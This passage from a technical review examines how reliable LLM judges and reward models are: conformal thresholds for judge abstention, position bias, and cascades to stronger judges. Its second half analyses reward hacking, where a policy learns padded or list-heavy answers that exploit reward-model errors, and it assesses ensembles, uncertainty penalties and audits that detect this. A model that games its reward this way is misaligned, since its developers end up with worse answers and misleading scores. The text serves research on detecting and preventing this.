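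Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ verdicts that each have a chance $R$ of being wrong. With $\delta = 0.10$, five errors in 50 verdicts give an upper bound of about 18% on $R$, so that threshold fails a 10% target. To meet the target, a threshold needs at least 22 pairs if there are no errors, because $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.10, and at least 38 if there is one error.

The method begins with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until the bound exceeds $\alpha$, then keeps the last threshold that passed. The fixed order protects against keeping a bad threshold that passed by chance. The method can keep a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$ however many thresholds follow.

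Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs for choosing thresholds and a target of 90% agreement with the majority of annotators. When they set GPT-4's threshold by the measured error rate alone, agreement reached the target in 47.5% of splits. This is roughly what we should expect, because if a threshold only just meets the target on labelled pairs, agreement on new pairs is about as likely to fall below the target as above it. Their own method succeeded in 90.8% of splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the two success rates were 54.4% and 91.0%.

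The extra reliability reduced coverage only slightly, from 58% to 56% of the summary pairs, partly because the method used three judges. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, GPT-3.5 judged the pair, followed by GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but if the score is poor, the judge abstains on nearly everything. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Most of the gain comes from averaging over several different prompts rather than from imitating real annotators, since examples with randomly assigned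 choices gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Asking in both orders

The JEV tests by Li and colleagues showed that some judges change even confident verdicts when the two answers swap places. In those tests, GPT-4.1 mini judged 350 JudgeBench pairs in both orders. It chose whichever answer came first both times on 83 pairs, and whichever came second both times on another 16.

SCOPE, the method by Badshah and colleagues, starts by removing this effect. It asks the judge about each pair twice. If $p_1$ is the probability the judge gives to answer A when A comes first and $p_2$ the probability it gives to A when A comes second, then

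$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p).$$

The verdict is the answer with the higher average probability, and the entropy $s$ measures the uncertainty. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second has an average of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.50. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15, the average is 0.55 and the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum, although each separate verdict looked confident. Entropy falls as the average probability of the chosen answer rises, so both rank pairs by certainty in the same order, and we can treat that average as the confidence.

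Averaging helps some judge models more than others. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, it raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.70 to 0.78 but hardly changed that of Llama-3.1-70B.

### Choosing the threshold in SCOPE

SCOPE's threshold rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to set limits on errors. These methods assume nothing about how the model works, but they do assume that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from one source are exchangeable.

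If a threshold accepts $c$ labelled verdicts that are right and $w$ that are wrong, it passes when

$$(1-\alpha)\,w - \alpha\,c \le -1.$$

Without the −1, the condition would only require a measured error rate of at most $\alpha$. The −1 leaves room for one new pair, which can add at most $1-\alpha$ to the left-hand side if the judge gets it wrong. At a 10% target, a threshold passes only if the judge gets at least ten verdicts right, plus nine more for every error.

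Here are 14 invented pairs with a 20% error target, so each right verdict subtracts 0.2 from the running total and each wrong one adds 0.8.

| Pair | Confidence | Verdict | Running total | Measured error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | −0.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | −0.6 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | −0.8 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | right | −1.0 | 0% |
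| 6 | 0.91 | wrong | −0.2 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.90 | right | −0.4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.88 | right | −0.6 | 13% |
| 9 | 0.86 | right | −0.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.83 | right | −1.0 | 10% |
| 11 | 0.80 | wrong | −0.2 | 18% |
| 12 | 0.74 | right | −0.4 | 17% |
| 13 | 0.66 | wrong | +0.4 | 23% |
| 14 | 0.57 | right | +0.2 | 21% |

The total reaches −1 after pair 5 and again after pair 10. SCOPE uses the lowest threshold that passes, so it accepts new verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.83. A rule based on the measured error alone would lower the threshold to 0.74. The test by Jung and colleagues would accept no verdicts, because at a 20% target it needs at least 11 correct verdicts before the first error.

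### How close SCOPE comes to its target

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 human-labelled pairs, excluding ties, from each of the benchmarks MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. They used half of each set to choose thresholds and half to test them, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table gives error rates on MT-Bench for a 10% target, with coverage in brackets.

| Judge | No threshold | Confidence above 0.9 | Threshold from measured error | SCOPE |
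|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% (100%) | 25.1% (91%) | 11.6% (10%) | 9.7% (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% (100%) | 23.1% (95%) | 12.4% (57%) | 9.8% (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% (100%) | 20.0% (93%) | 10.3% (43%) | 9.9% (50%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% (100%) | 18.4% (81%) | 10.2% (40%) | 9.8% (54%) |

These judges are far too confident for a confidence of 0.9 to be read as a 10% chance of error. Choosing the threshold from measured errors gets close to the target but misses it for all four judges.

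SCOPE also accepts more pairs than the measured-error rule for three of the judges, even though it is stricter. The extra coverage comes from asking the judges about each pair in both orders, while the simpler methods used confidence from a single order. With the same confidence scores, SCOPE could never accept more pairs than the measured-error rule.

Coverage depends heavily on the task. At the same target, SCOPE accepted 59% to 98% of RewardBench pairs, depending on the judge. On JudgeBench, it accepted 2% with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 11% with Qwen2.5-14B. SCOPE doesn't need many labels, as 200 labelled pairs gave nearly the same coverage as 1,000 in most combinations of judge and benchmark.

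### What the theorem promises

The SCOPE paper states a theorem that, if the cases are exchangeable, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most $\alpha$ on average over all the sets of labelled pairs that could have been drawn. This is a weaker guarantee than Jung's. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare answers, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so it was probably above 10% in nearly half of them. Someone who labels one set of pairs and sets one threshold may care more about the chance of exceeding 10% than about the average.

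The proof also has a gap, because it treats the new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs even after the labelled pairs alone have determined the threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. There is about a 20% chance that its ten most confident labelled verdicts are all correct, since $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$, and SCOPE will then find a threshold that passes at a 10% error target. But 15% of the new verdicts it accepts will be wrong. Abstaining on every pair on other occasions doesn't lower this error rate, because it adds no accepted verdicts to the average.

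In the experiments, confidence helped predict errors, and the average error rate stayed at or below 10% even with only 50 labelled pairs. The rule therefore seems to work well in practice, but the evidence for this is only empirical. Jung's test offers a stronger guarantee but accepts fewer pairs. In a comparison on MT-Bench by Badshah and colleagues, it accepted 17% to 23% of pairs, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE. Some of that difference is due to the stronger guarantee, and some to their version of Jung's confidence score, which could take only three values.

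### More than two candidates

Language model judges often have to pick the best of many answers, such as when a developer samples 20 responses and keeps one. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that confidence predicts agreement with people less reliably as the number of candidates grows. They counted how often the stricter of two confidence thresholds had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates, 24% with ten and 34% with 20. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, it happened in 46% of comparisons with 20 candidates. At 50%, raising the threshold would be as likely to lower agreement as to raise it.

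The researchers' explanation is that the probabilities have to add up to 1 over more answers. With 20 candidates, an answer with a top probability of 0.30 could be far ahead, with the others all at about 0.04, or barely ahead of a second answer at 0.29. Adding candidates also increases the number of strong alternatives. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) argues that the link between confidence and agreement can fail in practice more generally, and trains a separate confidence estimator to repair it.

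Li, Zhou and colleagues instead split the decision into two stages, the first of which makes a shortlist. For each labelled question, they record the rank the judge gave to the answer people preferred. With 99 labelled questions and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, they sort these ranks and take the 90th smallest. If it is 3, the shortlist for every new question is the judge's top three answers. If the new question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, its rank is equally likely to take any position when all 100 ranks are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 3 or lower.

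In the second stage, the method rescales the probabilities to the shortlist and uses the gap between the top two answers as its confidence. It then applies Jung's test to find a threshold with a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$, and abstains below that threshold. The combined promise is

$$P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{accepted}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha),$$

or 81% when both rates are 10%. It needs one further assumption, that the shortlist doesn't miss people's favourite more often on accepted questions than on others. This held in the settings for which the researchers show results.

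Within each stage, the stricter of two thresholds had lower agreement in at most 8% of comparisons. This is partly because each stage is an easier problem. The first stage succeeds if people's favourite is anywhere on the shortlist, and the second-stage figure excludes questions where the favourite didn't make the shortlist. Still, with ten candidates and an 81% target, the two-stage method accepted 64% of the summary questions for Qwen2.5-72B, with 88% agreement. Applying the same type of confidence score to all ten candidates at once accepted 50% of the questions, with 83% agreement.

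The claim that the single-stage guarantee breaks down with many candidates is less convincing. Jung's test checks each threshold separately in a fixed order, so if confidence is only weakly linked to agreement, the test should stop early and accept little, but the guarantee should still hold. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, single-stage agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it reportedly reached 81% in 48% of splits. With that average and standard deviation, it could not have reached 81% nearly that often.

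The human labels are indirect too. The original annotators compared two answers at a time, and the researchers treated the answer with the most wins as people's favourite. They completed the larger candidate sets with newly generated answers that no annotator had seen.

### Passing doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

When every pair needs a verdict, abstaining isn't an option, and a natural target is to lose little accuracy compared with the stronger judge. In the combination of JEV and GPT-6 from the previous section, Li and colleagues allowed a loss of at most two percentage points. For each of $n$ labelled pairs, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar d$ is the average and $s_d$ the standard deviation, a threshold passes when

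$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02.$$

The second term is the allowance for luck. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the combination gets two wrong that GPT-6 got right, and gets none right that GPT-6 got wrong. The average loss is exactly two points, but the allowance lowers the left-hand side to −0.043, so the threshold fails. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen without the allowance lost more than two points in about 45% of cases, compared with about 5% for thresholds chosen with it.

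The formula is only an approximation. If the two systems do equally well on all 100 pairs, $s_d$ is zero and so is the allowance. But a judge combination that really loses 3% of pairs would lose none of 100 pairs about 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tried the procedure on two new sets of pairs, fixing the whole protocol before calling any model. The first set came from PPE, a benchmark that pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the second from a part of JudgeBench with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 100 pairs from each set to choose a threshold, 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench, and ran the combination live on the rest.

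| | PPE (400 pairs) | JudgeBench (170 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 78.2% | 70.9% |
| JEV, then GPT-6 when unsure | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6 alone | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| Share passed to GPT-6 | 68% | 89% |
| Cost compared with GPT-6 alone | 69% | 91% |

The combination matched GPT-6 on both sets, with a 95% interval of ±0.7 points for the two sets together. It saved only a quarter of the cost because JEV was weak on these tasks, so the procedure sent most of the pairs to GPT-6. The earlier threshold of 0.9 would have saved 38% but lowered agreement by half a point. These results are good evidence that about 100 local labels can keep a cheap judge from lowering agreement by much, at least when the labels come from the same source as the new pairs.

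### When the new pairs are different

All of these methods rely on that similarity. Badshah and colleagues chose SCOPE thresholds on one benchmark and tested them on another, keeping the target error rate at 10%. For Qwen2.5-32B, a threshold from RewardBench gave a 20.3% error rate on Chatbot Arena, where the comparisons are harder to predict. A threshold from MT-Bench gave an error rate of only 3.5% on RewardBench, but accepted 67% of the pairs when it could have accepted 98%.

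Some changes do less harm. Jung and colleagues chose thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and their method still reached its target in more than 90% of splits. Other changes are easy to overlook. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data, so their results don't cover new data that includes ties. Training a chatbot to score well with the judge also changes the answers being judged.

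Even when the new pairs are exchangeable with the labelled ones, an acceptable overall error rate can hide a much higher one within a group, just as good overall calibration can hide poor calibration on hard questions. Li and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 as the second judge. They chose one threshold on a mixture of 64 RewardBench pairs and 32 JudgeBench pairs, without the allowance for luck. On new pairs, the combination did 0.8 points better than GPT-5.6 on RewardBench but 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench. Separate thresholds can fix this for groups known in advance, but each group then needs its own labels. With Jung's test and a 10% target, each group needs at least 22 accepted pairs, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

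### Agreement with the labels

The guarantee covers agreement with the labels, which for Jung and colleagues are the majority judgements of annotators. With three to five judgements per pair, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs the method accepted, compared with 82% on the pairs it declined. This suggests that the method declines pairs that people also find harder to agree on.

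Labels can also be wrong. Random mistakes make the judge look less accurate than it is, so SCOPE sets a stricter threshold. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels used to choose the threshold, coverage for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench fell from 51% to 14%, and the error rate against the original labels fell to 0.3%.

Annotators' mistakes are more dangerous when the judge shares them, because they make the judge look more accurate than it is. If annotators and the judge both prefer a longer answer that contains an error, the method counts the judge's verdict as right, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues had a member of their team review disputed labels without seeing the judges' verdicts. On 400 RewardBench pairs, JEV and GPT-6 disagreed 29 times, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 17 cases and with JEV in five. That put GPT-6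 three percentage points ahead in accuracy, although the two judges were equally accurate on the full RewardBench sample under the original labels.

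## When is a preference model confident and wrong?

Developers often use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The reward model was trained on earlier answers, so as the policy's training goes on, the reward model scores text less and less like its own data. If an odd kind of answer gets a high score for the wrong reason, the policy will produce more of it. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetition, padding and exaggerated style among the symptoms.

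### How selection finds the errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary. Their true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are full of headings and buzzwords. Their true quality is 1, but the reward model scores them at 5. The chance that $n$ samples include no padded answer is $0.99^n$, and the best of $n$ ordinary answers has an average quality of $4n/(n+1)$, so the selected answer has an expected quality of

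$$0.99^n \cdot \frac{4n}{n+1} + (1 - 0.99^n) \cdot 1.$$

| Answers sampled | Average score of the selected answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Selection works well with ten samples, but with 1,000 it almost always picks a padded answer. That answer scores 3 points higher than an ordinary answer of quality 2, so the reward model predicts a 95% chance that people prefer the padded one. If true quality predicts people's choices by the same Bradley-Terry formula, the real chance is 27%. An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly show the flaw, because only about 2% of random pairs contain a padded answer.

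Some errors are less harmful. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 100 answers averages 3.5, and half of that is error, but the selected answer's true quality still rises as more answers are sampled. It falls when the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them, as the padded ones are. For independent errors that follow a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the selected score overstates quality by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln n}$ on average, where $n$ is the number of answers and $v$ is the variance of the error. With $v = 1$, this limit rises only from 2.1 for ten answers to 3.7 for 1,000.

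Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented overoptimisation in language models in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies against weaker reward models. As training continued, the weaker models' scores diverged from the gold model's.

### Unfamiliar answers often raise uncertainty

Reward models trained separately on the same data should give similar scores to familiar answers and may give different scores to unfamiliar ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of several reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods lower the reward when the scores differ, and they reduced overoptimisation. Their advantage over a single reward model was clearer when training ran for longer, and the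 exact size of the variance penalty made little difference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones, for example, chose the better summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But during reinforcement learning they increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. So disagreement does tend to rise as a policy moves away from the original data.

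Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compared a reward model's uncertainty with the gap between its scores and those of a larger model that stood in for human preferences. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and the larger model had 13 billion. Every ten training steps, the researchers recorded both models' scores and the smaller model's uncertainty, calculated much like the Bayesian last layer described earlier. On both dialogue and summaries, uncertainty generally rose as the gap widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap widened. The same was true of an ensemble of five such models.

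This is good evidence that uncertainty can rise alongside reward hacking, but not that it gives early warning. Zhang, Ton and colleagues did not test for early warning, which would require fixing a threshold in advance and counting the training steps between uncertainty crossing it and true quality falling.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied when hacking begins, but their evidence is weak. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from three starting points that differed in how strictly earlier training had kept it close to its original behaviour. Three small reward models supplied the reward, and accuracy on school mathematics measured true performance. The strictest starting point led to the earliest hacking and the most disagreement, although its answers were closest to the reward models' training data.

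If this result held up, closeness to the training data would not be a reliable sign of safety. But three conditions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper also describes the correlation between disagreement and damage only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". The gap between reward and true performance was mostly negative, so the reward lagged behind performance, which is the opposite of reward hacking.

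Some detectors ignore confidence and measure how unusual an answer is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of features $z$. The detector compares these with the features of answers from before reinforcement learning, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

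The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as larger if the feature normally varies little. Reward-hacked answers consistently had much larger distances than normal ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar difference in the policy's activations, based on groups of eight overoptimised and eight normal answers. But a policy also changes when it improves, so a large distance is a reason to check an answer but doesn't show that it is bad.

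### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

A pessimistic reward is a score reduced to allow for uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how large the reduction should be. Standard training already subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. Their derivation imagines an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse, but who pays a similar cost of $\beta$ per unit of change. If $r$ is the uncertain score, the adversary can push the reward down to

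$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

When the possible scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

All three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are related to this result. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, and a very small one gives the lowest score in the ensemble. The bell-curve version is their variance penalty with its size already chosen.

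Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With $\beta = 1$, the bell-curve formula gives 0.92 and the exact one gives 0.54. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the bell-curve formula gives −2.92, which is far below the lowest of the ten scores. If all ten models score the answer at 3, the variance is zero and both formulas give 3, even if that score is too high.

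Hahami and colleagues name two preconditions. First, the reward model must produce a distribution of scores, which an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer can do but an ordinary reward model can't. Second, that distribution must be calibrated, so that its variance is large where the score is likely to be wrong. The second is harder to meet. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71% from sampling alone. Bradley-Terry training on single labels can also cause overconfidence, which makes calibration harder still.

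The derivation doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the cost of moving the policy equal to the cost of changing the reward distribution, although the two are different. They don't test the formula in training.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested an uncertainty penalty in training. On summaries, GPT-4 and human labellers judged the answers from the policy trained with the penalty better than the standard policy's in 50% of comparisons and worse in 30%. On dialogue, the figures were 33.5% and 27%. The paper's main method guards against errors in the reward model's weights as a whole instead of penalising each answer separately. It won 75% of summary comparisons with the standard policy and lost 18%, but some of that gain came from giving the method good reference summaries. Against standard training with the same references, it won 55% and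 lost 39%.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose UARM, a method for a common kind of training that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's influence on the policy, called its advantage, is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In one example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, so training moves the policy towards padded answers.

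UARM predicts a range of plausible scores for each answer. It uses labelled examples to set the width so that about 90% of the ranges contain the true grade, then gives answers with wide ranges less influence:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + v_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\mu$ is the group's average, $v$ is the estimated variance due to real differences in quality, and $v_i$ is the noise variance implied by the width of the range. If the noise variance is nine times the real variance, the first factor is 0.1. A factor this small would greatly reduce the padded answer's advantage if its range were wide. But $\mu$ is still the ordinary average, so the good answer, with a score of 8 against an average of 9, would still have a negative advantage.

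The published results test only the score ranges. The table gives the average error in predicted grades for the half of the answers with the least uncertainty. The baseline has no uncertainty estimate, so its half is chosen at random.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best of 12 other methods | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.595 | 0.458 | 0.423 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.832 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.206 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

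UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though only narrowly on UltraFeedback. It was tested on ordinary answers, not on those from a policy trained against the reward model. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments don't measure this. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy's answers move far from the calibration data, which is when the ranges matter most for training.

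### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes by comparing the policy's answers with the original preference data. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. After the policy was trained against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, probably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong.

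The reward models had all learned to favour the same features, despite their different random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The ensembles still helped on average. Summaries chosen by five models with different pretraining seeds beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those chosen by a single model. However, the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

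A policy can exploit a bias that is small in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that preferred answers in the HH-RLHF preference data averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A difference of 16 characters barely affects ordinary comparisons, but a policy can write answers that are several times longer.

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why disagreement misses such errors. Write each of $J$ reward models' errors as a shared part $c$ plus an independent individual part $u_j$. Averaging the scores gives

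$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The second formula leaves out the shared error. If five reward models all score an answer at 8, its true quality might be 8, or 5 with a shared error of 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can determine which is true.

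Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is $\rho$, then $J$ models reduce the error variance only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise looks like an error shared by all the others.

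They also tested whether a cautious rule would select better answers. A small model that was rarely right wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, and five reward models scored them. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the average score found a correct answer for 10% of the questions. The lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty each found one for 10.8%, or one more question. The best individual reward model found one for 7.5%. Combining models therefore seemed to help, but penalising disagreement added almost nothing.

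### Testing confidence by changing the style

A paired test can reveal a style bias that is invisible in any single prediction. It changes the wording or format of a comparison without changing which answer is better, then checks whether the reward model's confidence in the better answer falls. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, applied this test to 26 reward models with ten kinds of change. If $d_i$ is the fall in confidence on pair $i$, the size of the effect is

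$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean of } d_i}{\text{standard deviation of } d_i}.$$

Dividing an average fall of 10 percentage points by a standard deviation of 20 points gives 0.5. To check whether chance could explain the result, the test randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often this produces a result at least as strong as the real one.

These are counts from the published results on chat questions, for six of the ten changes:

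| Change | Where | Models with a significant fall, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| An irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Headings and lists | Answers | 9 |
| A longer, more detailed version | Answers | 4 |

Adding a meaningless web link to the prompt lowered confidence in half of the models. At least one change significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, and changes to both prompts and answers did so in 15. (The paper's text gives 21 instead of 15, which doesn't match its table.) Confidence was much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

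The low count for longer answers doesn't show that the models have no length bias. The test changes both answers in a pair, so the better answer doesn't necessarily become shorter relative to the worse one. Testing for a length bias would require lengthening only the worse answer.

If a reward model is less accurate in another language, its confidence in the better answer should move towards 0.5 after translation, so a fall in confidence isn't always a fault. A fall well below 0.5 is a serious failure, because the model is then confident in the worse answer. The effect size doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of fall.

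Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They took five reward models with low risk in the audit and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on data with the changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on the changed data was −0.88. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes makes a correlation look stronger, and the audit and the training used the same set of chat questions.

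### Wrong labels

If the training labels are wrong, a reward model can learn the wrong preference with high confidence. Oprea and Bâra give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for pranks to play on a nerd at school. The preferred answer recommends finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over a wallet or phone. The rejected one suggests filling the nerd's locker with dog poop. The label means only that the first answer is better than the second, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give high scores to advice on deceiving people.

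Random labeling mistakes tend to lower a model's confidence. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the share of labels favoring it is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A well-trained model would give 82%, just as it would if 18% of people really preferred the other answer. When annotators consistently make the same mistake, however, more labels make the model more confident in it.

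Uncertainty estimates don't solve this. The uncertainty from the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ* doesn't depend on which answer won, so reversing every label would reverse the model's preferences without changing its uncertainty. The members of an ensemble trained on the reversed labels would also agree with each other on the reversed preferences.

Low accuracy isn't a reliable sign of bad labels either. Oprea and Bâra's best model matched 72% of the HH-RLHF labels using only the text. Accuracy rose to 83% when they added the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. So at least some of the original errors came from the model, not from noise in the labels.

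Finding a preference model's consistent mistakes requires new judgements of quality from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. Another reward model may be a poor source. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the scores of two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Exact answer checking worked for mathematics, but a formal limit on the remaining error was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

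A large failure is much easier to detect. Suppose a reward model is 95% confident on each of 100 new pairs, and careful annotators agree with only 80 of its choices. If the confidence were calibrated, the chance of 80 or fewer agreements would be less than one in a million. The pairs need to include the policy's latest answers, because labels on older answers can't reveal an error that the policy has only recently begun to exploit.
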